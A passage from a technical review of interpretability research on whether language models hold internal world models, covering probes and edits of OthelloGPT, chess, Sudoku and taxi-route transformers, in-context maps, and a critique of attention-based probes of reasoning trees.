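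Probing the hidden states gave a consistent result. The probe distinguished empty from occupied tiles with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer and 98.9% accuracy after that layer's attention heads, but before its feed-forward block. Nearly all the information about empty tiles thus comes from one round of attention.

The researchers also compared 4,569 pairs of games, where one game contained a chosen move such as A4 and the other had a different legal move in its place. They measured how much each first-layer head changed the probability that A4 was empty. Some heads affected this probability only when the current player had placed the disc, and others only when the opponent had. This is because, as the attention weights show, these heads attend to every second move, so each gathers the discs of one player. They switch between odd and even moves as the turn passes, which would produce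 the labels "mine" and "yours" without a step that converts them from black and white.

### The feature for flipped discs

A disc may have been flipped since it was placed, so knowing who placed it is not enough to know its current colour. Nanda and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Most tiles don't flip on a given move, so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting no flip. They instead reported the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe detects. The score rose from 74.8 at x⁰ to 97.1 at x⁵, out of 100.

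To test whether the model uses this feature, they chose a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction from the hidden state. If the model uses the feature, it should then predict moves as though the flip had not happened. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, a reduction of 71%, so the feature influences the predictions. It gives less complete control of the board than adding "mine" or "yours" directly, which had cut errors by 96%.

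The flipped feature is an odd one for a transformer to have. A person following a game could remember the last board and update it with each flip. OthelloGPT can't update the board move by move, because that would take about as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60, and it has eight. It has to compute each position from the whole list of moves in a few layers. Nanda and colleagues regard the flipped feature as a clue to how it does this, but they did not find the rest of the mechanism.

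### Legal moves before the board

If OthelloGPT always computed the board before the legal moves, the full board should be decodable at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this at each point in a game. They applied the probes at every layer and noted the first layer at which all 64 tiles were right. They also multiplied each layer's hidden state by the matrix that normally produces the model's final predictions, and noted the first layer at which every legal move was rated above every illegal one.

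Early in the game, the correct board usually appeared at an earlier layer than the moves. From about move 30, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this happened more often as the game went on. In a growing share of late positions, the probes did not find the correct board at any layer.

Requiring all 64 tiles to be right is strict. A probe that is 99% accurate on each tile, with independent mistakes, gets the whole board right only 53% of the time, so one irrelevant mistake could make the board seem to appear late. The researchers therefore tried two looser criteria. One required only 90% of the tiles to be right, and the other required only the tiles that make the legal moves legal to be right. The moves still appeared before the board in late games.

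A plausible reason is that few tiles are empty near the end, and most of them are legal moves. A model that represents which tiles are empty, and perhaps roughly which discs surround them, can often identify the legal moves without representing the owner of every disc. Even over whole games, the top prediction after the first layer was a legal move 78.5% of the time, well before the layer where the probes were most accurate. This share rose at every later layer, reaching 99.9%.

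The model still uses its internal board in the second half of the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited that board after move 30, errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112, almost as far as in the main experiment. They propose that the model contains several circuits, one that uses the board and simpler ones that are enough for many late positions. Alternatively, the early layers may make a quick estimate of the legal moves, which later layers correct using the board. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, or why the probes become less accurate towards the end of a game. The simpler circuits may make an exact board unnecessary, or the model may have learned them because it could not compute late boards reliably.

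## Whether a decoded state is a world model, from 2023

The edits to OthelloGPT's board show that the model uses a state that a linear probe can read, but researchers disagree about whether this makes the state a world model. It does under the definition that Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) give in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They say a language model has a world model if a probe can recover a relevant property of the situation from its hidden states and those states causally contribute to its predictions. Other researchers also expect a model to treat all sequences that lead to the same situation alike, or to apply what it has encoded to new tasks.

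### Chess, Sudoku and real places

Nanda and colleagues' linear edits worked on the OthelloGPT trained on random games but worked poorly on the version trained on games between people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the set of human games was too small, and so trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times the number of human Othello games. The models read each game as text, one character at a time, and at least 99.6% of their moves were legal.

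A linear probe for each square classified it as empty or as holding one of 12 pieces, six kinds for each player. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's turns, which serves the same purpose as labelling pieces "mine" and "yours". The best probes were 99.6% accurate on the 16-layer model and 99.1% on the 8-layer one, compared with about 75% on copies with random weights.

Karvonen also edited the model's activations in 5,000 positions, subtracting the direction for a piece that the model was about to move and leaving the text of the game unchanged. The share of the 16-layer model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The model could achieve some of this gain just by not moving the missing piece. But only 85.4% of the new moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the edited one, for example because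 a piece moved to the vacated square. The edit also made the probe's reading of other pawns less clear.

The chess models also encoded the players' skill. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1,550 from those rated above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a model with random weights. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a high-skill direction to the 16-layer model's activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves had led the model to predict the moves of weak players.

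Chess and Othello boards divide naturally into squares, but the rules of Sudoku concern whole rows, columns and 3-by-3 boxes, each of which must contain every digit once. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. The model completely solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Linear probes for the digit in each cell levelled off at 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box made no errors in the middle layers.

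The rules explain this difference. For a given cell and digit, let r, c and b be 1 if the digit is already in the cell's row, column and box, and 0 otherwise. An empty cell can take the digit only if all three are 0, so the score

0.5 − r − c − b

is positive exactly when the digit is allowed. A linear probe can compute this score, and probes for the allowed digits were also perfect in the middle layers. But r, c and b do not reveal which digit a filled cell contains. All three are 1 if the digit is in that cell, and also if it is elsewhere in the row, column and box.

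Kniazev and Fijalkow tested whether the model uses the decoded state on 300 Sudoku puzzles. They edited the hidden state so that the digit the model was about to place seemed to be already in the cell's row, column and box. At layer 4, the edit lowered the logit of that placement by about 25, from an average of 16.8. The model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. With edits at layers 3 and 4, the new prediction was a valid placement on the original board about three-quarters of the time, so the edit had not just scrambled the hidden state.

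Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), looked for information about the real world instead of a game. Matsutani and colleagues place the study among work that probes hidden states and then intervenes on them. But a place's location doesn't change as a text goes on, so a probe for it doesn't test whether a model tracks a changing situation.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model's next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard fitted linear maps from one model's hidden states to another's, rather than training probes for the board, and found that the mapped states were very similar.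 They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes gave. But they compared hidden states and did not edit them, and two models' states could also be similar because both represent the legal moves but not the full board.

### Different routes to the same state

A model can predict legal moves without representing the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one-seventh has no information about the grid. If the grid has 1,000 rows, the model's moves are still legal in more than 99% of states, because the columns are rarely full. Two different states may allow the same moves for a long time before a sequence of moves is legal in one but not the other.

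Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after one, and checks whether it also accepts them after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 1%. A single disagreement counts as a failure. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the correct sequence but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real.

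They applied both tests to transformers trained on directions, such as "east" and "north", for taxi rides on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were valid. They also tested the two OthelloGPT models of Li and colleagues. The last column of the table shows how often a model still completed a valid route or game when a random valid move replaced its own choice 10% of the time.

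| Training data | Linear probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Taxi, simulated traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | – | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
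| Othello, random games | – | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The taxi models show that a state can be easy to decode even when the model's predictions are inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency in the two shortest-route models may come from unfamiliar input, because the test reached each intersection by random walks. That explanation does not apply to the model trained on random walks, which failed half of the compression tests even though a probe could read its position 99% of the time. This model scored 100% when the test compared only the next turn, so its errors appeared further along the route.

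Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by this model's routes. Its streets ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just occasional slips.

The Othello model trained on random games, which Nanda and colleagues probed and edited, passed every test. Transformers trained to predict the next token therefore do not always have this inconsistency. In both settings, models trained on random sequences did better than those trained on purposeful ones, perhaps because random sequences cover more of the possible states.

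The training objective may matter too. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained small transformers to find routes through graphs. On random graphs, hidden states for routes with the same goal and next position had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 when the model learned to predict one token at a time, and 0.44 when it learned to predict four. But the similarity between states with the same goal and different next positions also rose, from 0.11 to 0.30. They found that predicting several tokens can encourage illegal shortcuts between states that share a future, and proposed an additional training loss that ties the model's predictions to the hidden states along the actual route.

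### New tasks and narrow rules

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, propose a stricter test, based on what a model learns from a small amount of new data. They give each state an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a few labelled sequences, and examine its predictions for others. Over many such datasets, they measure

R = P(same prediction | same state) and
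D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

A model that extrapolates from the state should score high on both R and D. A model that always predicts 1 would get a perfect R but a D of zero.

Vafa and colleagues' most striking example is a transformer trained on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. When they fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. A program that searches for formulas found a different nonsensical law in these predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. The same program recovered the correct law each time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the masses, velocities and positions directly.

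For Othello, the researchers rescaled both measures so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The transformer trained on moves scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training therefore did not make the transformer more likely to extrapolate from the board. Its predictions, like those of the four other kinds of network in the study, were more alike for boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves. The researchers also fine-tuned models to write out the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those of the true board.

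Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on heuristics suited to their original task. They cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues that calls an Othello model's computations a "bag of heuristics", the phrase Nikankin and colleagues used for arithmetic. On this view, OthelloGPT uses many narrow rules, each useful in some positions, instead of one general procedure for working out the board.

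A state can determine a model's predictions even if it is partial or produced by narrow rules. The edits to OthelloGPT are direct evidence of this. A collection of rules could write the state of each tile into the residual stream, where later rules could read it. The Sudoku model's state is partial by the standard of the cell probes, but it contains what the model needs to find a valid placement, and editing it changes the placement.

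Most of this disagreement is about which ability the term "world model" should describe. Editing a hidden state tests whether the model uses that state for the task it was trained on, while fine-tuning tests how readily the model learns a different task. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a failure afterwards does not show that the original model made no use of the board state. Vafa and colleagues report in one passage that about 90% of top moves were legal and in another that nearly 100% were, whereas OthelloGPT reached 99.99%. If the lower figure is right, their models may have learned the board less well than OthelloGPT did.

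### Valid actions in plans

Planning problems let researchers compare what a probe can decode from a model with what the model's own probabilities imply. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, a robot arm stacks blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block only when it is empty and nothing is on top of the block. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on complete plans for Blocksworld and one other planning problem.

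The researchers stopped each of the model's plans at a random step and appended every possible next action, valid or not. They then used linear probes to predict from the hidden states whether the action was valid and whether facts such as "block 1 is on block 2" were true. They also tested whether the average log probability of the action's tokens distinguished valid from invalid actions.

Probes could decode whether an action was valid and some, but not all, of the facts. In some models, the hidden states separated valid from invalid actions even though the output probabilities distinguished them poorly. Training on random walks generally gave better results on both tests than training on efficient plans, which agrees with the taxi and Othello results.

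As in Yuchi and colleagues' comparisons of numbers, the probes had an advantage, since the models had seen only valid plans. A low output probability is also ambiguous, because a model trained on efficient plans should assign one to a legal but useless action, such as picking up a block and putting it back. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the model fails to use what it encodes about validity, and neither test changes the hidden states to check whether the model uses it.

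### A map learned from the prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether a language model can learn a new world from its prompt, where all the models so far had learned theirs in training. They assigned common words to the points of a grid or ring and gave the model a long list of words produced by moving between neighbouring points. If "apple" is next to "car" on the grid, for example, the two words often appear one after the other. With enough of the list, the words' hidden states took on the layout of the grid, even though the words are unrelated in ordinary language.

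Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models can use such a map. They tested Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 13B on square grids of 16 and 25 words and on lines of the same lengths. They measured the map without training a probe, mainly through its normalised Dirichlet energy:

energy = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring words / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of words.

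A lower energy means that neighbours on the map have more similar hidden states. For example, four words in a line might have hidden states at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The squared distances between neighbours then sum to 3 and those between all pairs sum to 20, so the energy is 3/20, or 0.15. If the middle two states were swapped, the energy would be 0.45. In general, as the models read more of the list, the energy fell and distances between hidden states matched distances on the map more closely.

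In one experiment, the models had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word. They did this reliably when the list was part of their own reply and the next word followed immediately. Accuracy dropped when the list was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the next word. The map was about equally good in both cases, and a longer list did not help.

In a harder task, the list came first, followed by pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was low in most settings and reached about 40% on the 16-word grid. Even there, the model may have made little use of the map. The two-step rule has only eight possible pairs on this grid, and the prompt showed six of them. Those pairs and the new word use 13 of the 16 words, so a model that guessed among the other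 three would be right a third of the time.

As a control, Lepori and colleagues included every word's coordinates in the prompt. Some models then exceeded 75% on the 16-word grid, so inability to learn the rule was not the whole problem. The map was also less distinct in the hidden states of the example pairs than in those of the list, which suggests that it did not carry over to where the model had to use it.

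GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which could write a chain of thought, did better on some of the line tasks, but their accuracy fell sharply on the grids. The Gemini models were almost always right when the prompt included the coordinates. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" when it is decodable but plays no causal role in the response. They infer from the models' failures that the maps were largely inert, but they did not erase or edit the maps to test this.

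### Examples from other worlds

Matsutani and colleagues found that worked examples can improve performance on this task. Each example had its own list of fruit names, pairs illustrating a two-step move, and an answer. The fruits were in different places each time, so the model could not copy a map between examples. As the number of examples increased from 0 to 32, accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. It rose even when the examples used grids of a different shape. GPT-6.1 Terra, answering without a chain of thought, exceeded 80% with 32 examples.

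Much of this gain comes from elimination, because the examples also teach a model that the answer is a fruit the pairs have not yet used. When the researchers shuffled the final list, destroying most of its information about neighbours, the three Qwen3 models they studied in most detail were nearly as accurate as before. But on a 4-by-4 grid, among answers that named one of the three remaining fruits, accuracy was above the one-third expected from guessing. Shuffling the list clearly lowered the accuracy of the larger commercial models, so these models did benefit from the map.

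To find out what changed inside the Qwen3 models, the researchers trained probes to recover the map. For most grids, a matrix W turned each fruit's hidden state into two coordinates, z = Wᵀh. The probe then predicted the probability that fruits u and v are neighbours as

p = σ(β − ‖zᵤ − zᵥ‖²),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) and β is a trained constant. The probability is high when the two points are close together.

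The worked examples did not make the map easier to decode. At layer 20 of Qwen3 4B, the AUROC on the 4-by-4 grid was 0.78 without examples and 0.76 with 16. Replacing the hidden states with random numbers gave about 0.5. An untrained transformer would have been a harder baseline.

Adding examples to the prompt did change the map's position in the hidden states. At the last layer, a probe trained on prompts without examples scored 0.66 on hidden states from prompts with 16 examples, while one trained on such prompts scored 0.74. On a scale where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical, the overlap between the two probes' planes was 0.75 in an early layer and 0.19 at the last. Even 0.19 is well above the overlap of two random planes in a space of 2,560 dimensions, which would be less than 0.001.

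Matsutani and colleagues found that the average shift of the hidden states is nearly orthogonal to the plane of the map. This is weak evidence by itself, because a random direction in so large a space would also make an angle of about 88° with a given plane. They also rely on the probe scores and overlaps. The hidden states of the fruits in the example pairs also came to match the map more closely, which reduces the deficit that Lepori and colleagues had observed.

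The researchers then erased the map from the final list at every layer, retraining the probe and repeating the erasure 20 times. As a control, they removed random directions orthogonal to the map, matching the erasure in number of dimensions and size of change. The table shows how far each intervention lowered the log probability of the correct answer on the 4-by-4 grid. A value of 0.1 means the probability fell by about 10%.

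| Model | Map erased, no examples | Random, no examples | Map erased, 16 examples | Random, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Adding worked examples to the prompt increased the damage from erasing the map, relative to the random-removal control, in all 15 combinations of model and grid. The increase was statistically significant in 12 of them. The absolute damage from erasing the map increased in only eight. The relative increase was so consistent because random removal always did less damage when the prompt included examples.

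The erasure was also incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe at layer 20 of Qwen3 4B still scored about 0.70 without examples and 0.68 with 16, so the experiment measures only the effect of weakening the map.

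## Reasoning trees read from attention, 2023

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) searched attention weights for the steps that lead from the statements in a problem to its answer. The probes for Othello boards, street maps and plans are instead used to find a situation in a model's hidden states. MechanisticProbe, the probe Hou, Li and colleagues used, is a k-nearest-neighbour classifier that takes a simplified form of the attention weights as input. *Understanding Diverse Reasoning Procedures in Foundation Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hoveyda, Kareem and colleagues, 2025) lists it under linear probing, although it is not a linear probe on hidden states.

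Attention moves information between tokens, so it is a natural place to look for the statements a model combines. Other researchers had already used attention to predict grammatical structure. Hou and colleagues wanted a classifier too simple to learn much of the task by itself, so they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights to train. It stores labelled examples and labels each new case by a vote among the closest ones. The released code, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), uses the eight closest examples and gives nearer ones more influence.

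This classifier is simple, but unlike a linear probe, it can draw boundaries of any shape. It could therefore separate the four combinations of disc owner and turn that a linear probe for black and white cannot separate. A high score means that the attention weights differ between classes, but not necessarily that a linear boundary can separate them.

### What a reasoning tree is

A reasoning tree is a diagram of how the statements in a problem combine to give the answer. Suppose a problem includes the fact "Charlie is blue", the rule "If someone is blue then they are kind", and several statements about other people. The question is whether Charlie is kind. Only the fact and the rule belong in the tree. The fact is a leaf, at height 0, and the rule that applies to it is at height 1. The tree's depth is its greatest height, which is 1 here.

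In the reasoning tree for finding the k-th smallest number in a list, the leaves are the k smallest numbers and the root is the k-th smallest. In the list 9, 4, 12, 7, 15 with k = 3, the leaves are 4, 7 and 9, and the root is 9.

The tree describes a correct way to solve the problem, and the researchers know this solution in advance. The probe tests how well the model's attention matches the tree.

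### Two classifications and a score

LLaMA 7B computes millions of attention weights for a 100-token input, which is too many to compare directly. Hou and colleagues kept only the attention from the end of the input, where the model predicts its answer, and averaged it over the heads in each layer. For GPT-2, which has 12 layers, this leaves 12 values for each number in the list. The statements given to LLaMA contain several tokens each, so the researchers also averaged over the tokens of each statement and took the largest value over the tokens of the question.

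They then discarded the layers whose attention contributed little to LLaMA's performance on the task. With four worked examples in the prompt, switching off attention in 13 of the 32 layers for one task and 15 for another reduced performance by only about 2%. Nearly all of these were upper layers, so most of the necessary movement of information between tokens happens in the lower layers.

The probe uses the remaining values for two classifications:

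- **Selection** decides whether each statement belongs in the tree.
- **Height** decides where in the tree each useful statement belongs. The classifier receives only the statements that really are useful, so it cannot lose points for mistakes in selection.

Hou and colleagues measured both with the macro F1 score, which computes F1 for each class and takes the average, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. They compared the result with the same probe on a model with random weights:

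score = (F − F_random) / (1 − F_random).

For example, if F is 0.95 and F_random is 0.60, the score is 0.35/0.40, or 0.875. The probe achieves seven-eighths of the possible improvement over the random network. The published scores are these values times 100.

In GPT-2's task, a random network gives the probe little or no information about which numbers are useful. When k is 1, only one number in 16 is useful, so a classifier that calls every number useless gets an F1 of 0.968 for the useless numbers and 0 for the useful ones, an average of 0.484. The probe on a random GPT-2 scored 0.4838.

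### The k-th smallest of 16 numbers

Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each k from 1 to 8, using about 980,000 random lists of 16 single-token numbers. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 never gave the right answer. The table shows its accuracy after fine-tuning and the probe's scores before and after.

| k | Accuracy after (%) | Selection before | Height before | Selection after | Height after |
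|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.63 | 7.09 | – | 92.94 | – |
| 2 | 99.42 | 5.88 | 20.65 | 93.71 | 98.05 |
| 4 | 94.89 | 20.73 | 8.04 | 88.34 | 92.52 |
| 6 | 92.62 | 24.82 | 11.18 | 86.89 | 95.06 |
| 8 | 91.29 | 22.30 | 1.06 | 78.73 | 93.93 |

Fine-tuning thus made GPT-2's attention clearly distinguish the k smallest numbers from the rest, and the k-th smallest from the other small ones. The low scores before fine-tuning are a useful control because they come from the same architecture and the same lists. Ordinary language training had made its attention only slightly sensitive to the numbers' size.

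The researchers then repeated the probing with the attention from only the first layer, the first two layers, and so on. The selection score was high after the first few layers and then rose gradually. The height score did not become high until layer 10 of 12. Average attention by layer showed the same pattern, with lower layers attending to the k smallest numbers and upper layers to the k-th smallest. Hou and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 first narrows the list and then picks the answer.

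They also tried lists of 64 numbers with k up to 32. As k increased, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 15%. The selection score stayed above 30, while the height score dropped to zero when k reached about 20. They took this as further evidence that the model works in two successive steps and that the second fails first.

### Facts and rules in ProofWriter

The second task used a dataset from *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) of small, computer-generated logic problems in simple English. Each problem lists facts and rules, and the model has to decide whether a given statement is true. In a proof, when facts satisfy the conditions of a rule, the rule yields a new fact. At depth 0, the statement is already among the facts, so the model only has to look it up. At depth 1, it has to apply one rule.

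Hou and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B with four worked examples in the prompt. On depth-0 problems, the model was right 82% of the time with four examples, but 50% with none and 54% with eight. They also fine-tuned a version of LLaMA, which answered every problem correctly. The table gives the results for depth 1.

| Statements in the problem | Accuracy, four examples (%) | Selection, four examples | Height, four examples | Selection, fine-tuned | Height, fine-tuned |
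|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.12 | 44.83 | 93.34 | 48.14 | 96.22 |
| 8 | 92.19 | 27.39 | 83.75 | 40.09 | 96.44 |
| 12 | 90.53 | 26.23 | 77.58 | 32.70 | 93.45 |
| 16 | 89.55 | 17.18 | 77.85 | 21.07 | 89.31 |
| 20 | 88.38 | 11.10 | 79.99 | 15.84 | 94.11 |
| 24 | 86.13 | 9.39 | 80.32 | 17.33 | 94.42 |

The prompted model's selection score fell from 44.83 to 9.39 as the number of statements rose from 4 to 24, while its height score stayed near 80 or above. Hou and colleagues write that fine-tuning always raised the scores and infer that it makes the model follow the tree more closely. The scores did rise throughout the table, but at depth 0 the selection score fell from 57.21 to 49.08 after fine-tuning.

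The low selection scores reflect the limits of the probe more than those of the model. With 24 statements, the fine-tuned LLaMA had a selection score of 17.33 but still answered every question correctly. Unless it had found a shortcut, it must have distinguished the useful statements from the useless ones, so the averaged attention weights miss most of what it relied on. The classification also becomes harder as statements are added. If a proof needs one fact and one rule, half the statements are useful in a problem with four, but only one in twelve is useful in a problem with 24. Unless the two classes are well separated, most of a useful statement's eight nearest neighbours will then be useless, and the probe will misclassify it.

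The high height scores have a different problem. In a depth-1 proof, the statement at height 0 is always a fact and the one at height 1 is always a rule, so the height classifier can succeed by telling facts from rules, without any information about how they fit together. A trained model might attend differently to the two because rules are usually longer, because they begin with words such as "if", or because the released code places them after all the facts.

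In problems with only two statements, the probe told the fact from the rule perfectly even when LLaMA had random weights. The formula for the height score then gives 0/0, although the paper lists a score of 100. With four or more statements, the raw score on the random network was between 44 and 55, so the trained model's attention does add information. The paper does not report running the same classifier on facts and rules that the proof does not need. If the classifier separated those equally well, the height score would reflect the type of sentence rather than the proof.

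The random baseline is also less comparable to the prompted model than it looks, because the two differ in more than their weights. In the released code, the random LLaMA receives no worked examples and keeps all 32 layers. The code also averages its attention over the question's tokens, but takes the maximum for the prompted model.

### School science questions

The third task used multiple-choice science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The original questions have no reasoning trees, so Hou and colleagues took a subset from *STREET* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of problems with annotated reasoning steps. The subset was too small for fine-tuning, so they tested only LLaMA, with four examples in the prompt.

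| Depth of the tree | Accuracy (%) | Selection | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.32 | 97.49 | 61.73 |
| 2 | 55.41 | 96.49 | 53.40 |

Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy. The selection scores on ARC are far higher than on ProofWriter, even though LLaMA answered far fewer ARC questions correctly. Hou and colleagues take these scores to mean that the probe can easily detect useful statements in ARC.

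The data preparation suggests a less interesting explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues put the premises needed for each answer directly into the text, so there are few irrelevant facts to reject. The released code for MechanisticProbe treats every unit of text in the annotated problem except the final answer as a statement. These units appear to include the question and the answer options, which the tree leaves out. If so, the probe mostly had to distinguish scientific facts from a question and its options. The prompt also seems to include the annotated intermediate conclusions, in which case LLaMA did not have to derive them.

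### The order of the layers in LLaMA

On ProofWriter with four examples, LLaMA's selection score stopped improving at layer 2, while its height score rose until the middle layers. When Hou and colleagues scored the two heights separately, they could identify statements at height 0 from layer 2 on, but statements at height 1 only in the middle layers. The order was similar on ARC. They concluded that LLaMA, like GPT-2, finds the useful statements first and then works out the next step.

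This description of the early layers is too strong for longer problems. With 20 statements, the selection score had levelled off by layer 2, but its final value was only 11.10. The probe may also be detecting simple word matching in these layers. A question about Charlie shares a name with the facts about Charlie, and a head that attends to repeated words would favour those facts without any reasoning. The rule in a depth-1 proof need not mention Charlie, which could explain why it becomes identifiable later.

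### Removing attention heads

Ravichander, Elazar and their colleagues had shown that a model may not use the information a probe can read from it. Hou and colleagues therefore removed attention heads from GPT-2 to test whether the model used this information to find the k-th smallest number in a list.

For each of the model's 144 heads, they calculated how its average attention was spread over the 16 numbers, once in order of size and once in order of position in the list. They measured the spread with entropy:

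entropy = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of attention that each size or position receives. A head that always attends to the smallest number has a size entropy of zero. Its position entropy is high, because the smallest number can be anywhere in a random list. A head that always attends to the fifth number in the list has the opposite pattern. Most heads clearly belonged to one type or the other.

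Removing the 10% of heads with the lowest size entropy caused a large drop in accuracy. Removing the 40% with the lowest position entropy had little effect, and when k was 1, accuracy remained high even with 90% of the heads removed in this order. The large drop therefore was not simply the result of damaging the model.

The researchers infer that GPT-2 reasons by following the tree. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that GPT-2 needs the heads that respond to size. Any method of finding the k-th smallest number would need to compare sizes, even one that never singles out the k smallest as a group. The order of the two steps also remains untested, since the researchers removed heads by their entropy rather than by the step they were supposed to perform. They did not repeat the test on LLaMA.

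A stronger test would redirect the late attention from the third smallest number to the fourth and check whether GPT-2 then output the fourth. This would be similar to Li and colleagues' edits to OthelloGPT's board.

### Attention to the answer

GPT-2's high height scores may have another explanation, which Hou and colleagues do not discuss. The correct answer is one of the numbers in the list, so the model has to get that number's identity to the last token to output it. The obvious way is for a head in an upper layer to attend to the number and copy it. Late attention to the answer would then be strong however the model found it. The model might have followed the tree, or compared the numbers in some other way in its hidden states, which this probe does not read.

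Copying would also explain why the height score becomes high only at layer 10 and why it collapses on the lists of 64 numbers. If the model attends to whichever number it is about to output, then whenever its answer is wrong, its late attention will be on the wrong number and a probe for the correct number will fail. A researcher could separate the two explanations by checking whether, when the model answers wrongly, its late attention is on the correct number or the one it outputs.

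This objection doesn't affect the selection scores, because a model that only copied the answer wouldn't need to attend to the other small numbers. The selection scores are therefore the better evidence for an intermediate step. The objection also matters less for ProofWriter, where the model answers "true" or "false" and can't copy the answer from a fact or rule.

### Probe scores and correct answers

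On ProofWriter, Hou and colleagues tested whether the probe's scores correlated with LLaMA's accuracy. They drew 2,048 random batches of 64 to 128 problems and measured accuracy and both scores on each. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the selection score.

These correlations are between batch averages, so they do not establish that LLaMA is more likely to solve a particular problem when the probe can read its tree. Drawing thousands of batches from the same dataset makes the estimate more precise, but it does not add new kinds of problem or rule out a common cause. One possible common cause is the number of statements in a problem. In the released code, each batch mixes problems of different lengths, and both accuracy and the height score tend to be higher for short ones. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the selection score depends on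 it even more. If length were the whole explanation, the two probe scores should have risen and fallen together, but the correlation between them was almost exactly zero.

The researchers also tested robustness by negating one statement that the proof did not need, which should leave the answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by around 10% in batches with a height score below 70 and rose by around 4% in batches with high scores. They concluded that LLaMA's predictions are more reliable when its attention encodes the correct tree.

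The released code for this test contains an error. To check that a statement is not needed, it searches for the statement's text in the proof, but the proof contains only labels such as "rule2". The search never finds a match, so the code always negates the first sentence of the problem, even if the proof depends on it, in which case a changed answer may be correct. If the published figures came from this version of the code, they do not measure robustness to irrelevant changes.

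### Shallow trees and averaged heads

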